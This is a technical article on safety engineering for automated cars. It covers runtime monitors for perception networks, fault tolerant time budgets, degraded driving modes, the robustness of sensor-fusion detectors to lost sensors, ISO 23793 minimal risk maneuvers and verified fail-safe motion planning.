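
Suppose a person in a dark coat stands in front of a dark hedge, about to cross the street. The camera network classifies that part of the image as background, with a high score. The processor and memory pass their tests. The street, time of day and weather are within the ODD. Repeated runs of the network agree, and the image resembles thousands in the training set. The radar picks up a weak echo, but the tracking software discards it as clutter. No monitor raises a flag, so the system doesn't start a fallback, even if the fallback maneuver is well designed.

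Czarnecki ranks a network's possible outputs for a pedestrian by how they affect safety. The network may output "pedestrian", "pedestrian or cyclist", or a category so broad that it includes empty road. Even the broadest of these is grounds for the car to slow down, but "road" alone is not.

A rough calculation shows how good a monitor would have to be. If a learned component makes dangerous errors at a rate $\lambda$ and the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of them, the rate of undetected dangerous errors is

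$$\lambda_u = \lambda(1-c).$$

If dangerous errors occur once per 1,000 hours, the monitor would have to catch 99.99% of them to bring the undetected rate down to $10^{-7}$ per hour, which the EU regulation uses as an indicative criterion for deaths. This is stricter than necessary, because many missed errors would not kill anyone, but even a much lower target is hard to demonstrate. To show a catch rate of 99.99% with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent dangerous errors and a monitor that missed none of them. The errors would also have to resemble those that occur in service, and nobody has collected the rarest of those.

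### The time budget

Even a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. ISO 26262 calls the time available the fault tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) sets out how the standard divides it. The time to detect and confirm the fault, plus the time to react, must be less than the whole interval:

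$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}} < t_{\text{tolerant}}.$$

At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 meters per second. If the system takes 0.5 seconds to detect a fault and 0.3 seconds to react, the car covers about 14 meters during detection and 8 during reaction before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 96 meters, so the car stops about 118 meters from where the fault occurred.

Whether 0.8 seconds is fast enough depends on the fault. Suppose the car has 0.9 meters of free space on each side in its lane and a steering fault pushes it sideways. At a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², it reaches the lane line after 1.3 seconds, so the response comes in time. At 3 m/s², it reaches the line after 0.77 seconds, just before the response begins. Infineon's *32-bit TriCore™ AURIX™ TC3xx microcontroller*, a chip maker's document, gives a far tighter limit of 60 milliseconds for an electric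 motor that produces unrequested torque.

Engineers also have to decide when a hazardous event begins, which can be a matter of judgment. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) proposes a measurable threshold for each combination of malfunction, hazard, driving situation and effect (such as a side collision). Testers inject a fault, measure how long the car takes to cross the threshold, and use the shortest time measured for each hazard.

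The layout of the computers also affects the time budget. A function spread over many computers accumulates delays between them. Moving it to one central computer cuts those delays but creates a single point of failure. A backup computer that stays off until needed saves energy, but its start-up time also counts against the budget, as Schorn notes. If it took two seconds to start, a car at 100 km/h would travel about 56 meters before the backup was ready.

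The time budget is hard to apply when a detector is confidently wrong. The interval starts when a fault occurs, but a detector that works as built has no fault, even when it misses a pedestrian. An engineer could instead start the interval when the pedestrian first comes into view, but if no monitor detects the error, there is no detection time to include in the budget.

A second limit applies after the reaction. A car that cannot simply switch off goes into emergency operation, in which a backup or a reduced set of functions drives it toward a safe state. ISO's guidelines to the standard call the permitted duration the "emergency operation tolerant time interval". It is limited because the backup usually has no backup of its own, so a second fault could leave nothing in control. If the designers allow 60 seconds, a car traveling at 80 km/h can cover about 1.3 kilometers, so a rest area 2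 kilometers ahead is out of range even if it is the safest place to stop.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applies the strictest car safety level, ASIL D, to the logic that switches between the normal and backup channels. The logic must select the correct channel and complete every switch within the fault tolerant time interval. An error in this logic can be worse than the original fault, because it can give a broken channel control of a car that was working properly.

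### How the decision logic avoids switching back and forth

If a monitor triggered a fallback at every odd reading, the car would stop repeatedly, and a needless stop on a busy road is dangerous. Systems therefore usually confirm a reading before acting on it. If a monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand, acting on every alarm would produce 36 false fallbacks an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row cuts the rate to about one in 28,000 hours, if the false alarms are independent. It also delays a real fallback by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 meters.

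The real gain is likely to be smaller, because false alarms often share a lasting cause. Low sun in the lens for a full second would produce ten alarms in a row. Confirmation can also delay a correct alarm by more than the planned wait. If the monitor has a 90% chance of catching a real error in each check, again independently, it raises alarms in all of the first three checks only 73% of the time.

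A measurement that hovers around a limit can make a system switch back and forth repeatedly. If a car slows down whenever its sensing range falls below 120 meters and speeds up whenever the range exceeds 120 meters, it might change speed several times a minute in patchy fog, which would confuse the drivers behind. Engineers avoid this by using two thresholds, which is called hysteresis. The car might slow down below 120 meters but return to its former speed only after the range has stayed above 150 meters for ten seconds. The delays for slowing down and speeding up need not be equal, because slowing down late can kill someone, while speeding up late does little harm.

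Some designs replace the timer with a check. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), which is driving software, a recovery maneuver must pass a full check before it starts. Lighter checks during the maneuver can interrupt it if a hazard appears or the car stops making progress. When the maneuver ends, the normal driving software resumes only if one of its proposed paths passes the full check. If no path passes, the car brakes, although braking has not passed that check either. The last resort therefore has less assurance than the options it replaces, which is hard to avoid when every checked option has failed.

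The European Commission's 2026 valet-parking rule does not treat a brief positioning error as grounds for a minimal risk condition once the car confirms that it is still inside its ODD. The rule sets no time limit for this confirmation, though the car travels 8.3 meters each second at the maximum speed of 30 km/h. A needless stop would be inconvenient, because the only way the rule mentions to end a minimal risk condition is for a driver to take over manually. The rule also requires a direct stop after damage, but this happens only if the system recognizes the damage.

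Once the system has confirmed a problem, it must decide how strongly to respond. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) assigns this decision to a module that classifies the severity of the fault. If the car can safely continue, perhaps with reduced functions, the controller works around the faulty part. If not, the module starts a maneuver toward a safe state. Choosing the right response depends on diagnosing the fault correctly. A blocked camera and a camera with an unsuitable neural network may produce similar symptoms, but cleaning the lens helps only if the camera is blocked.

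### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that covers the steps from monitoring to fallback for a car's perception software, and reports tests of parts of it on a real car. The primary perception path runs several different neural networks at once and merges their lists of objects. The fallback path, which uses no learning, groups LiDAR points into clusters and fits simple shapes of fixed size to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

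The Function Monitor checks for disagreement among the networks. It calculates a "Safe Zone" around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions, and discards every object outside it. This prevents alarms over harmless differences, such as a distant car that only the LiDAR can detect. For the remaining objects, the monitor compares the class, distance and size that each network reports. The permitted differences come from an analysis of the hazards that such errors could cause. A majority of the networks must confirm each object before the system uses it.

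The Anomaly Monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data, using methods such as autoencoders on the raw camera image. It is meant to flag unfamiliar behavior as well as unfamiliar objects. Aslam and colleagues give the example of a cyclist doing a wheelie, which might be new to a network that recognizes bicycles well. Because the monitor is also a learned component, it can be wrong with high confidence too.

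The two flags lead to different responses:

| Flag | Response in the design | Response in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Merge the outputs of all the networks | No emergency stop |
| Function Monitor | Exclude the inconsistent network and continue with the others | Emergency stop |
| Anomaly Monitor | Switch to the path without learning, then drive on under restrictions or stop | Emergency stop |

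Either flag also starts a recording, which engineers can use for retraining. If the car cannot resolve a problem, a remote operator takes over responsibility, and the car gets it back only after the operator confirms that the problem is over. Aslam and colleagues left the detailed voting and switching logic, and how the two monitors interact, to later work.

The monitors were tested on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. The roof carried three LiDARs, four color cameras, a depth camera and a satellite positioning receiver. The tests used only the front LiDAR, one color camera, the depth camera and the receiver. The car ran two networks, one processing camera images and the other LiDAR data.

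To test the Function Monitor, the team put a box with a poster of a car on the road. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the LiDAR network registered only a few points and did not classify them. When the poster entered the Safe Zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. Comparing the two networks thus exposed an error that no hardware test can find. With only two networks, however, there is no majority when they disagree, so the test could not show the system excluding a faulty network and driving on. The method also fails in the most important case, when neither network reports an object, because the monitor then has no disagreement to flag.

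In a test of the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The training data contained pedestrians but none lying down. The monitor flagged the scene and the car made an emergency stop. The team then retrained the perception network with the recording and repeated the test. This time the network recognized the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor did not flag the scene. The result shows that the loop from alarm to recording to retraining works for that scene, but not that the network had learned to recognize people lying in other positions, in other clothes or at night.

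Both monitors therefore worked in the scenes chosen for them, but the results are qualitative. Aslam and colleagues report no detection rates, false alarm rates or response times, so nobody can yet put the design into a time budget or calculate $c$ for it. They also tested each monitor separately and did not validate the switch to the path without learning. This matters because a path that represents pedestrians as cylinders of fixed size may not recognize a person lying down, even if it still registers an obstacle. The alarm would then be correct, but the fallback would have a similar weakness to the network it replaced.

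### Studying the monitor and the fallback together

A monitor's value depends on the fallback it triggers. In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) include both in one mathematical model of a level 4 highway system. They compare four designs and calculate how each moves over time from normal operation to a safe stop or an unsafe state.

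In one design, three channels each perform the whole driving task with different software, and two simple voting units compare the results. Healthy channels may choose slightly different paths, so the voters accept outputs that are similar enough. If no two agree, the voters output nothing and the car carries out a minimal risk maneuver stored in advance. In the model, this maneuver ends in a safe state with probability $p_{\text{MRM}}$ and in an unsafe state otherwise. If two channels produce the same wrong output, they form a false majority, and the car follows it without any fallback.

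Another design uses a separate monitor to judge the planned paths. The car may follow a dangerous path if the monitor wrongly accepts it. Wrongly rejecting a good path may disable a working driving channel and force the car into degraded operation. A stricter monitor usually accepts fewer dangerous paths but rejects more good ones.

A simplified calculation shows why the two parts belong in one model. If a monitor catches a dangerous error with probability $c$, the chance that the car both notices the error and reaches a safe state is

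$$P = c \times p_{\text{MRM}}.$$

If a monitor catches 99% of errors and the fallback maneuver succeeds 95% of the time, the system safely handles about 94% of errors. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 95%, so the designers would gain more by improving the maneuver.

Drago and colleagues assume constant failure rates and no repair, so a channel that has failed stays failed. These assumptions fit a broken computer better than a learned detector, which may miss one pedestrian and recognize the next.

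*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the car's state over a fixed number of future steps before the car carries out a command. If any predicted step is unsafe or makes the rest of the trip impossible, the monitor replaces the command with cautious lane-following at a lower speed. This can save the time the car would lose by waiting for a limit to be crossed. But the prediction starts from what the car has perceived, so if the perception software missed a person, steps that would hit that person will look safe.

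## Driving on with reduced ability

A car that has confirmed a fault does not always have to stop. If a side camera fails on a quiet street, finishing the trip slowly may be safer than standing in the lane. A degraded mode is a set of restrictions that keeps a car within what it can still do safely. To design one, engineers have to work out which kinds of driving remain safe after each loss. Some plausible pairings are:

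| Lost ability | Permitted behavior | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the forward sensing range | Drive more slowly | The car must be able to stop within the distance it can see |
| View to the rear | Stay in lane and brake gently | There may be a faster car in the next lane or another close behind |
| View to one side | Use simpler roads, without traffic crossing from that side | The car cannot tell whether a junction is clear |
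| Part of the braking force | Drive more slowly and leave longer gaps | Every stop takes more distance |
| A backup computer | Take a short route to a depot | The next fault could leave nothing in control |

A car that loses a backup computer still drives as well as before, but it should keep driving only for a limited time. The restriction therefore applies to its route rather than its speed.

Some faults need no restriction because the design has a reserve. Mut, of the German Aerospace Center, distinguishes the ODD from the system's capability, meaning all the scenarios the system can handle safely. In one example, the capability covers braking forces up to 3 kilonewtons, while the ODD includes only forces up to 2. A fault that cut the capability to 2.5 would use up half the reserve and leave the ODD intact.

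For larger losses, *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* distinguishes three policies: normal driving, degraded driving, and a minimal risk maneuver only. The choice affects what hardware the car needs, since driving on usually takes more working parts than stopping. Brettin and colleagues add that a remotely driven vehicle should operate only where it could still carry out a minimal risk maneuver, a condition that seems just as sensible here.

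### Capability graphs

A capability graph, also called a skill graph, systematically shows what a fault affects. Engineers break the driving task into abilities such as changing lanes, then break each ability into the ones it depends on, down to individual sensors and actuators. Each ability, sensor and actuator gets a quality measure. When a rear radar fails during a trip, its measure drops, and so do the measures of everything that depends on it, including lane changes. The planning software then excludes any maneuver whose measure is too low.

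The graph needs a rule for combining measures. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* gives one for overlapping sensors. If sensor $i$ contributes $q_i$, a number between 0 and 1, the sensors together provide

$$1-\prod_i (1-q_i).$$

With two sensors that contribute 0.7 each, the result is 0.91. If one sensor fails, the result falls to 0.7, or 77% of the original. The framework then compares sensing with the other layers the task needs, such as computing and braking, and takes the lowest. If braking has fallen to 60%, overall ability is also 60%. The formula is a rule of thumb, although it resembles the probability that at least one sensor works. Engineers have to separately model conditions such as fog, which can weaken both sensors at once.

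An overall figure can also hide a gap in one direction, so the framework runs a second check for each region around the car. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two automated cars approach an intersection, both intending to go straight. One cannot see behind it. It can still cross, but it should not brake hard, because another car may be following closely. The other cannot see to its left, where crossing traffic may come from, so its only safe option is to stop.

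Nolte and colleagues express this with sets. If $A_{\text{env}}$ contains the actions that the surroundings allow and $A_{\text{int}}$ those that the car's remaining abilities allow, the car may choose only from

$$A_{\text{adm}} = A_{\text{env}} \cap A_{\text{int}}.$$

They also caution that planning decisions of this kind can take seconds. A critical error needs a much faster response, so the car may also need a separate fallback layer.

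### Restricted domains and micro-ODDs

The restricted operational domain that Czarnecki's slides describe comes from Ian Colwell and colleagues' *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (2018). Nolte and colleagues describe the full procedure:

1. Health monitors report the condition of the car's subsystems.
2. A manager works out which parts of the ODD are now off limits.
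3. Another monitor checks whether the car is inside what remains.
4. A supervisor selects an operating mode, which may be an emergency maneuver.

Colwell reports a working proof of concept in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a University of Waterloo thesis. The 2018 design left open how the planning software should use the monitoring results. It also depends on the health monitors, which can miss a network that performs badly.

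The micro-ODD starts from the car's surroundings instead of its condition. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) were trying to prove that a car keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, and found that the distance required varies enormously with grip. For example, suppose two cars are traveling at 90 km/h, the leader can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), and the follower responds after half a second. If the follower can count on braking at 0.6 g or more, it needs a gap of about 41 meters. If it may be on ice, with only 0.05 g, it needs 695 meters, a gap no one would tolerate on a dry summer road.

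Their solution is to divide the ODD into many small regions, each with strict limits on conditions such as grip and slope. Engineers calculate the worst case within each region and can test it physically. On the road, the car estimates which region it is in and applies that region's rules. It can also switch regions based on what it expects to happen. For example, if a ball rolls into the street, a child may follow, so the car switches to a region with a very low speed. If it is forced outside every region, it takes a defensive action, usually a stop.

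Splitting a region is worthwhile only if it lets the car drive noticeably more freely in a common situation and the car can tell the two halves apart. To tell them apart, the car might have to brake lightly now and then to check its brakes. Regions can also represent faults. If worn brakes guarantee only 0.3 g of deceleration, the gap in the example grows from 41 to 100 meters.

The proof holds only if the car has picked the right region, as Koopman and colleagues acknowledge. Their method separates what they can prove from what the car has to estimate, and they left the mathematics of switching between regions to later work. If a learned component estimates whether the road is icy, its mistakes can invalidate the proof.

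### How sensing range limits speed

Suppose a car at speed $v$ detects a stationary obstacle at the edge of its sensing range $R$. It travels $vt$ during its response time $t$, then $v^2/(2a)$ while braking at a constant deceleration $a$. To stop in time it needs

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \leq R.$$

Solving for the speed gives

$$v \leq a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2R}{a}} - t\right).$$

With $t = 0.5$ s and $a = 4$ m/s², a range of 150 meters allows about 118 km/h and a range of 60 meters allows 72 km/h. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a 60% loss of range requires only a 39% reduction in speed. This makes slowing down an effective response to a weakened forward sensor.

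The value of $R$ should be the distance at which sensing is currently reliable. Stelzer, Strasser and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real-World Environments*, tested a way to adjust it. They mounted three short-range optical distance sensors, a camera and a radar on a research vehicle. In bright sunlight, their software reduced the range within which it accepted readings. They also showed that a car can recover part of a lost view. When the middle distance sensor failed, a pedestrian disappeared from the distance data. The other two distance sensors widened their fields of view within milliseconds, and the pedestrian reappeared in less detail. These tests were demonstrations and did not provide detection rates.

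The formula leaves out a good deal:

- **Oncoming traffic.** If another car approaches at the same speed and both drivers need to stop, each has only half the range. A range of 150 meters then allows about 81 km/h.
- **Small or hidden objects.** A sensor may detect a truck at 150 meters and a loose tire at 50. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 10 meters ahead was never visible at the edge of the range.
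- **Traffic from the side and rear.** A car that slows to 72 km/h while the next lane moves at 118 km/h becomes an obstacle itself. During a five-second lane change, a car in that lane gains about 64 meters on it, so it needs a long view to the rear.
- **Errors in the range.** If the car assumes 60 meters but actually detects an obstacle at 40, it is still traveling at about 46 km/h when it reaches the obstacle. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in time, but only on a road with good grip.

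### When a fused network loses a sensor

Losing a sensor may do more to a learned detector than shorten its range. Many detectors combine camera images and LiDAR data in one network. In BEVFusion, a widely used design, one part of the network turns the images into a grid of features seen from above, and another does the same with the LiDAR data. Shared layers then use both grids to find objects.

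In normal training, the shared layers always receive both grids, so they learn to depend on the combination. They probably depend most on the LiDAR, because it measures distance directly, while distance has to be inferred from images. If the LiDAR grid goes blank, the shared layers receive an input unlike anything in training, and their output can be useless even though the camera grid is as good as before.

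Researchers usually measure this on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a LiDAR. The main score is mean average precision (mAP), here on a scale from 0 to 100. It rises when a network finds more of the real objects, reports fewer false ones and places them accurately. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, compared ten fusion networks, including their own, MoME. Some of their mAP scores were:

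| Condition | BEVFusion | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 68.5 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| All cameras lost | 58.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| LiDAR lost | 0.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| LiDAR limited to 120° | 22.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Simulated dense fog | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| Simulated snow | 62.8 | 62.6 | 63.5 |
| Simulated sun glare | 64.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| Real night scenes | 42.8 | 42.8 | 43.0 |

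Six of the ten networks scored below 1 without LiDAR. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.9, so the images held plenty of useful information that the fusion networks could not use without LiDAR. Losing the cameras was much less serious, and all ten networks still scored at least 53.9. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) likewise found that blocked cameras had little effect while the LiDAR stayed clean.

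The score measures whether a network finds and locates objects such as cars and pedestrians, which suits LiDAR, but not whether the car can see that a traffic light is red. A car with only LiDAR might detect almost every vehicle at an intersection and still should not cross, because it cannot see the color of the light. The score is therefore not enough to show that a car can do without its cameras.

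### Training and designs that reduce the loss

The simplest remedy is to remove sensors at random during training, so that the network learns to work without them. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) tested this on BEVFusion in *SB-BEVFusion*. They trained on a mix of examples with both sensors, only cameras and only LiDAR, and averaged the two grids when both were available. They left the parts that process each sensor unchanged and retrained only what comes after. The mAP rose from 1.1 to 20.0 with cameras alone, from 56.4 to 64.5 with LiDAR alone, and from 66.9 to 67.4 with both, so the added robustness did not lower mAP when both sensors were available. The result also supports the explanation above, because it shows that the camera features were already usable before the retraining.

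*MambaFusion* (2026) used a similar method, with a 15% chance of removing a sensor during training. Its network kept 85% of its mAP after losing the cameras and 67% after losing the LiDAR. The paper concludes that this preserves "essential safety margins", but mAP can't show that because safety isn't proportional to detection accuracy.

A modular design keeps the sensors more separate. MoME has three decoders, which turn features into detected objects. One uses camera features, one uses LiDAR features and one uses both. A small router assigns each possible object to one of them. When the LiDAR covers only 120°, the router sends 62% of the possible objects to the camera decoder, which is probably why MoME does so much better than BEVFusion in that test. The router adds only 4 milliseconds of processing time to a single-decoder design.

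Choosing between decoders is difficult. Park and colleagues also tried running all three and keeping the most confident answer, but with both sensors working, mAP fell to 33.4 because the decoders' confidence scores were not comparable. A car with a completely separate camera-only network as a fallback would face the same problem if it chose by confidence. It could instead switch when the LiDAR stops sending data, but this would not work if the LiDAR kept sending bad data. DETR3D's 34.9 gives a rough idea of what the car would gain from switching.

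*Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) deals with sensors that still send data after that data has become corrupted. It adds small modules that repair each sensor's features before fusion and leaves the original network unchanged. This improved robustness in the paper's tests. It may also make updates easier to check, since engineers would not have to retrain the main detector, although they would still need to test the detector and modules together.

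### Bad weather

Simulated weather lowered the scores much less than a missing LiDAR did. Fog lowered BEVFusion's score by about 14 points, and those of CMT and MoME by only 3 or 4. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports an average loss of 6.7 mAP points over a range of simulated corruptions, and less than 3 in bad weather. In real rainy scenes from nuScenes, MoME scored 72.2, slightly above its overall result. All three networks in the table scored far lower in real night scenes, at about 43. Those scenes also contain different traffic, so darkness may not explain the whole drop.

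A failed sensor and bad weather together are much worse than either alone. In simulated snow, the camera-only networks in Park and colleagues' comparison scored between 2.0 and 5.7. A car that has lost its LiDAR might therefore drive on slowly in clear weather but have to stop when it starts to snow. Colwell's design can express this kind of restriction.

MoME's router does not respond to weather in this way. It sends 92% of possible objects to the camera decoder when the LiDAR is missing and 100% to the LiDAR decoder when the cameras are missing. In fog it sends 99% to the decoder that uses both, more than in clear conditions. MoME scores well in fog, so this may often be the right choice. But Park and colleagues trained the router only on complete sensor losses, so it had no examples of a sensor that was present but unreliable. *SARFusion* (2026) adds an estimate of how reliable each sensor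 is in the scene as a whole, which is meant to fix this.

Essl and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to handle missing sensors barely helps it handle corrupted ones. They tested five kinds of corruption at three severity levels and measured performance with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as size and speed. Averaged over all 15 cases, BEVFusion scored 52.7 and the version trained on mixed sensors scored 53.2.

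The retrained network scored 35.7 in the worst fog of a test labeled "camera fog", but 69.6 with the cameras removed. If the fog affected only the images, switching the cameras off would have nearly doubled the score. But the benchmark behind the test also has a fog model for LiDAR, and if both sensors were foggy, the two scores are not comparable.

### Gradual decline and sudden failure

"Graceful" suggests that performance falls in small steps as conditions get worse. Essl and colleagues' results for the original BEVFusion show that this depends on the problem (scores are NDS):

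| Corruption | None | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR out of step in time | 70.3 | 62.8 | 53.9 | 46.8 |
| Motion blur | 70.3 | 66.9 | 58.7 | 49.9 |
| Fewer LiDAR beams | 70.3 | 63.4 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Fog | 70.3 | 64.8 | 59.8 | 34.5 |

Timing errors lower the score fairly steadily. Fog lowers it by about 5 points at each of the first two steps and by 25 at the last. An engineer who tested only mild and medium fog would expect a score of about 55 in severe fog, which is about 20 points too high. The levels are not necessarily equal steps in visibility, so part of the drop may come from how the benchmark defines "severe".

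Driving can fail suddenly even when detection declines smoothly. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) studied 72 artificial disturbances to camera and LiDAR data. They first applied the disturbances to recordings, then used the ones that ran fast enough on live sensor data from a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h on a public street. They tested two systems. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other found obstacles by grouping LiDAR points, without learning.

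For the steering network, larger errors on the recordings correlated only moderately with more failures on the road (rank correlation 0.56), and none of the five worst cases on the recordings was among the five worst on the road. One image filter caused very little steering error on the recordings, but at its highest severity the car hit an obstacle after completing 96% of the route. Similarly, the LiDAR system kept 96% of its detections on average under one type of noise, but the car failed at every severity tested. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw detections of parked vehicles disappear and reappear between frames during the drives, which probably disrupted the path planner but doesn't show up in an average detection rate.

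When the software blanked out parts of the image, the car's average sideways error before it failed was about a fifth larger than in successful runs, so a monitor that watched for drifting might have predicted the failure. With the image filter, the error before the failure was no larger than usual, so such a monitor could not have predicted it.

Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the steering network on artificially disturbed images, then tested it in a car with real mud on the windshield, raindrops, low sun and a wet road. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one. They trained and tested on the same street with one car, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result shows that sudden failure can depend on training as well as on the sensor and the weather.

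A car's ability to identify which kind of decline it is in depends mostly on whether the loss is visible from outside the network. A simple timer can detect a dead LiDAR, but not a fogged camera that keeps sending images. When the camera is fogged, the value of $R$ in the speed formula is unknown. Engineers can't get it from a benchmark score such as mAP, which averages over objects at many distances and in all directions. They would need the detection rate for each type of object at each distance, with each sensor missing or impaired. Until they have that data, a cautious design would slow the car in response to simpler evidence, such as active wipers or a temperature near freezing, even when the network reports no fault.

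## Planning and carrying out the minimal risk maneuver

When no degraded mode is safe enough, the car has to stop. It must choose a place, plan a path there that avoids everyone else on the road, and brake without causing a crash behind it.

### The maneuvers in ISO 23793

ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), classifies minimal risk maneuvers (MRMs) for light-duty vehicles at automation levels 3 to 5 and sets requirements and tests for the two simplest types. In August 2024, ISO registered a project for a second part, which covers stopping on the shoulder.

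| Type | What the car controls | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1, straight stop | Speed only | Wherever its path leads |
| 2, in-lane stop | Speed and steering | In the lane it was already using |
| 3, road shoulder stop (draft part 2) | Speed and steering | On the shoulder |

The numbering has changed. An early ISO proposal had five types, where type 3 was a stop in the adjacent lane, type 4 a stop on the shoulder and type 5 a stop in a parking lane.

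A straight stop suits a car that has lost steering control, but the road must be fairly straight. Braking at the EU's 4 m/s², a car needs 96 meters to stop from 100 km/h. If its wheels point straight ahead on a curve with a radius of 1,000 meters, it ends up more than 4.5 meters to the side, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

In ISO's example of the full sequence, the ADS goes from normal operation to the maneuver, then to the minimal risk condition (MRC), then to holding the car at a standstill, and finally to manual driving. The standard also provides for changing the type of maneuver partway through, which a car might need if it is heading for the shoulder and finds a parked truck there.

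ISO reserves the maneuver for when the ADS cannot continue the driving task. Once the maneuver has started, the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself. A car that pulls over to wait out a shower while still within its ODD is therefore not performing an MRM. The car should stop as safely as possible, even if that takes longer, and it may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. Collision avoidance runs separately and in parallel, so the car can still brake hard for a pedestrian during an otherwise gentle stop.

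At level 3, the maneuver can begin because a person has not responded. Under ISO's standard for motorway chauffeur systems, which drive within one highway lane, the system requests a takeover, keeps driving for a time and then stops if nobody takes over. ISO 23793-1 sets requirements for when a person takes over during the maneuver. Its two test procedures cover the basic maneuver and such a takeover, and specify conditions for the surroundings, the test course and the vehicle. Passing them does not show that a car would start the maneuver when it should, because the standard does not cover detection.

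In their paper on the ODD of remotely driven cars, Brettin and colleagues argue that a stop made without analyzing the surroundings should not count as an MRM. Such a stop may end in an MRC, but so may any other maneuver. The ISO standard seems compatible with this view, since it has a section on detection capability even for the straight stop.

### Keeping a verified stop ready

A car in dense traffic may have no time to work out a safe stop after something has gone wrong. One solution is to have a stop ready at all times. Magdici and Althoff, in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a planner that always maintains an emergency maneuver to a standstill. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, extended the idea so that the car stays safe indefinitely after the maneuver ends. In every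 planning cycle, their system does the following:

1. The main planner proposes an intended path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. A prediction program calculates every place that each of them could legally occupy at each moment.
3. The system finds the last point on the intended path from which the car can still avoid all those places.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as a standstill in a suitable area.
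5. If steps 3 and 4 succeed, the car may follow the intended path as far as that point. If either fails, the car continues on the path it verified in the previous cycle, including the fail-safe trajectory at its end.

The proof that this works is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle it has either a newly verified path or the previous one, which is still valid because it already allowed for everything other road users could legally do. The car therefore always has a safe option, as long as the assumptions hold.

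Pek and Althoff rule out machine learning for the fail-safe planner because that planner must meet strict time limits and be auditable. The main planner can be any kind, including a learned one. In one of their tests on a BMW 7 Series, the intended motion consisted of random steering and acceleration. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) reports a more direct test in urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, where the main planner ignored other road users and the car still executed only safe trajectories.

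The fail-safe trajectory can avoid an obstacle by braking or by swerving into the next lane. For a stationary obstacle, Pek and Althoff's formulas for the distances required reduce to

$$d_{\text{brake}} = v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad d_{\text{swerve}} = v\left(\delta + \sqrt{\frac{2w}{a_{\text{lat}}}}\right),$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\delta$ the reaction time, $a$ the braking deceleration, $w$ the sideways distance to the next lane and $a_{\text{lat}}$ the sideways acceleration. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.3 seconds, $a$ is 8 m/s², $w$ is 3.5 meters and $a_{\text{lat}}$ is 6 m/s². At 50 km/h the car needs 16 meters to brake and 19 to swerve. At 100 km/h it needs 57 meters to brake but only 38 to swerve, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The swerving formula covers only the move across, and the car then needs more room to straighten out.

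Pek and Althoff's planner swerves only if braking alone would not avoid a collision. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* recommends a straight emergency stop whenever a crash is unavoidable, because swerving while braking adds more risk than it removes. These positions are compatible because Pek and Althoff's car swerves only along a path it has verified as collision-free.

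The fail-safe trajectory still works when the main planner's prediction is wrong because another driver does something legal but unlikely, such as braking hard on an empty road. The guarantee no longer applies if the other driver breaks the rules, for example by cutting in, although the system can adjust its prediction once it detects the violation. Pek and Althoff point out that their car would not be accountable for such a collision, but this helps the manufacturer more than the passengers.

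A perception error is more serious because the proof assumes that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If a learned detector misses a pedestrian, the prediction program doesn't predict that pedestrian's movement, and the system can verify a path that hits them.

The method offers some protection if the sensors fail altogether. The last verified trajectory allows for every legal movement of the road users the car had detected, so it should remain usable without new observations. The car must still be able to determine its own position, steer and brake.

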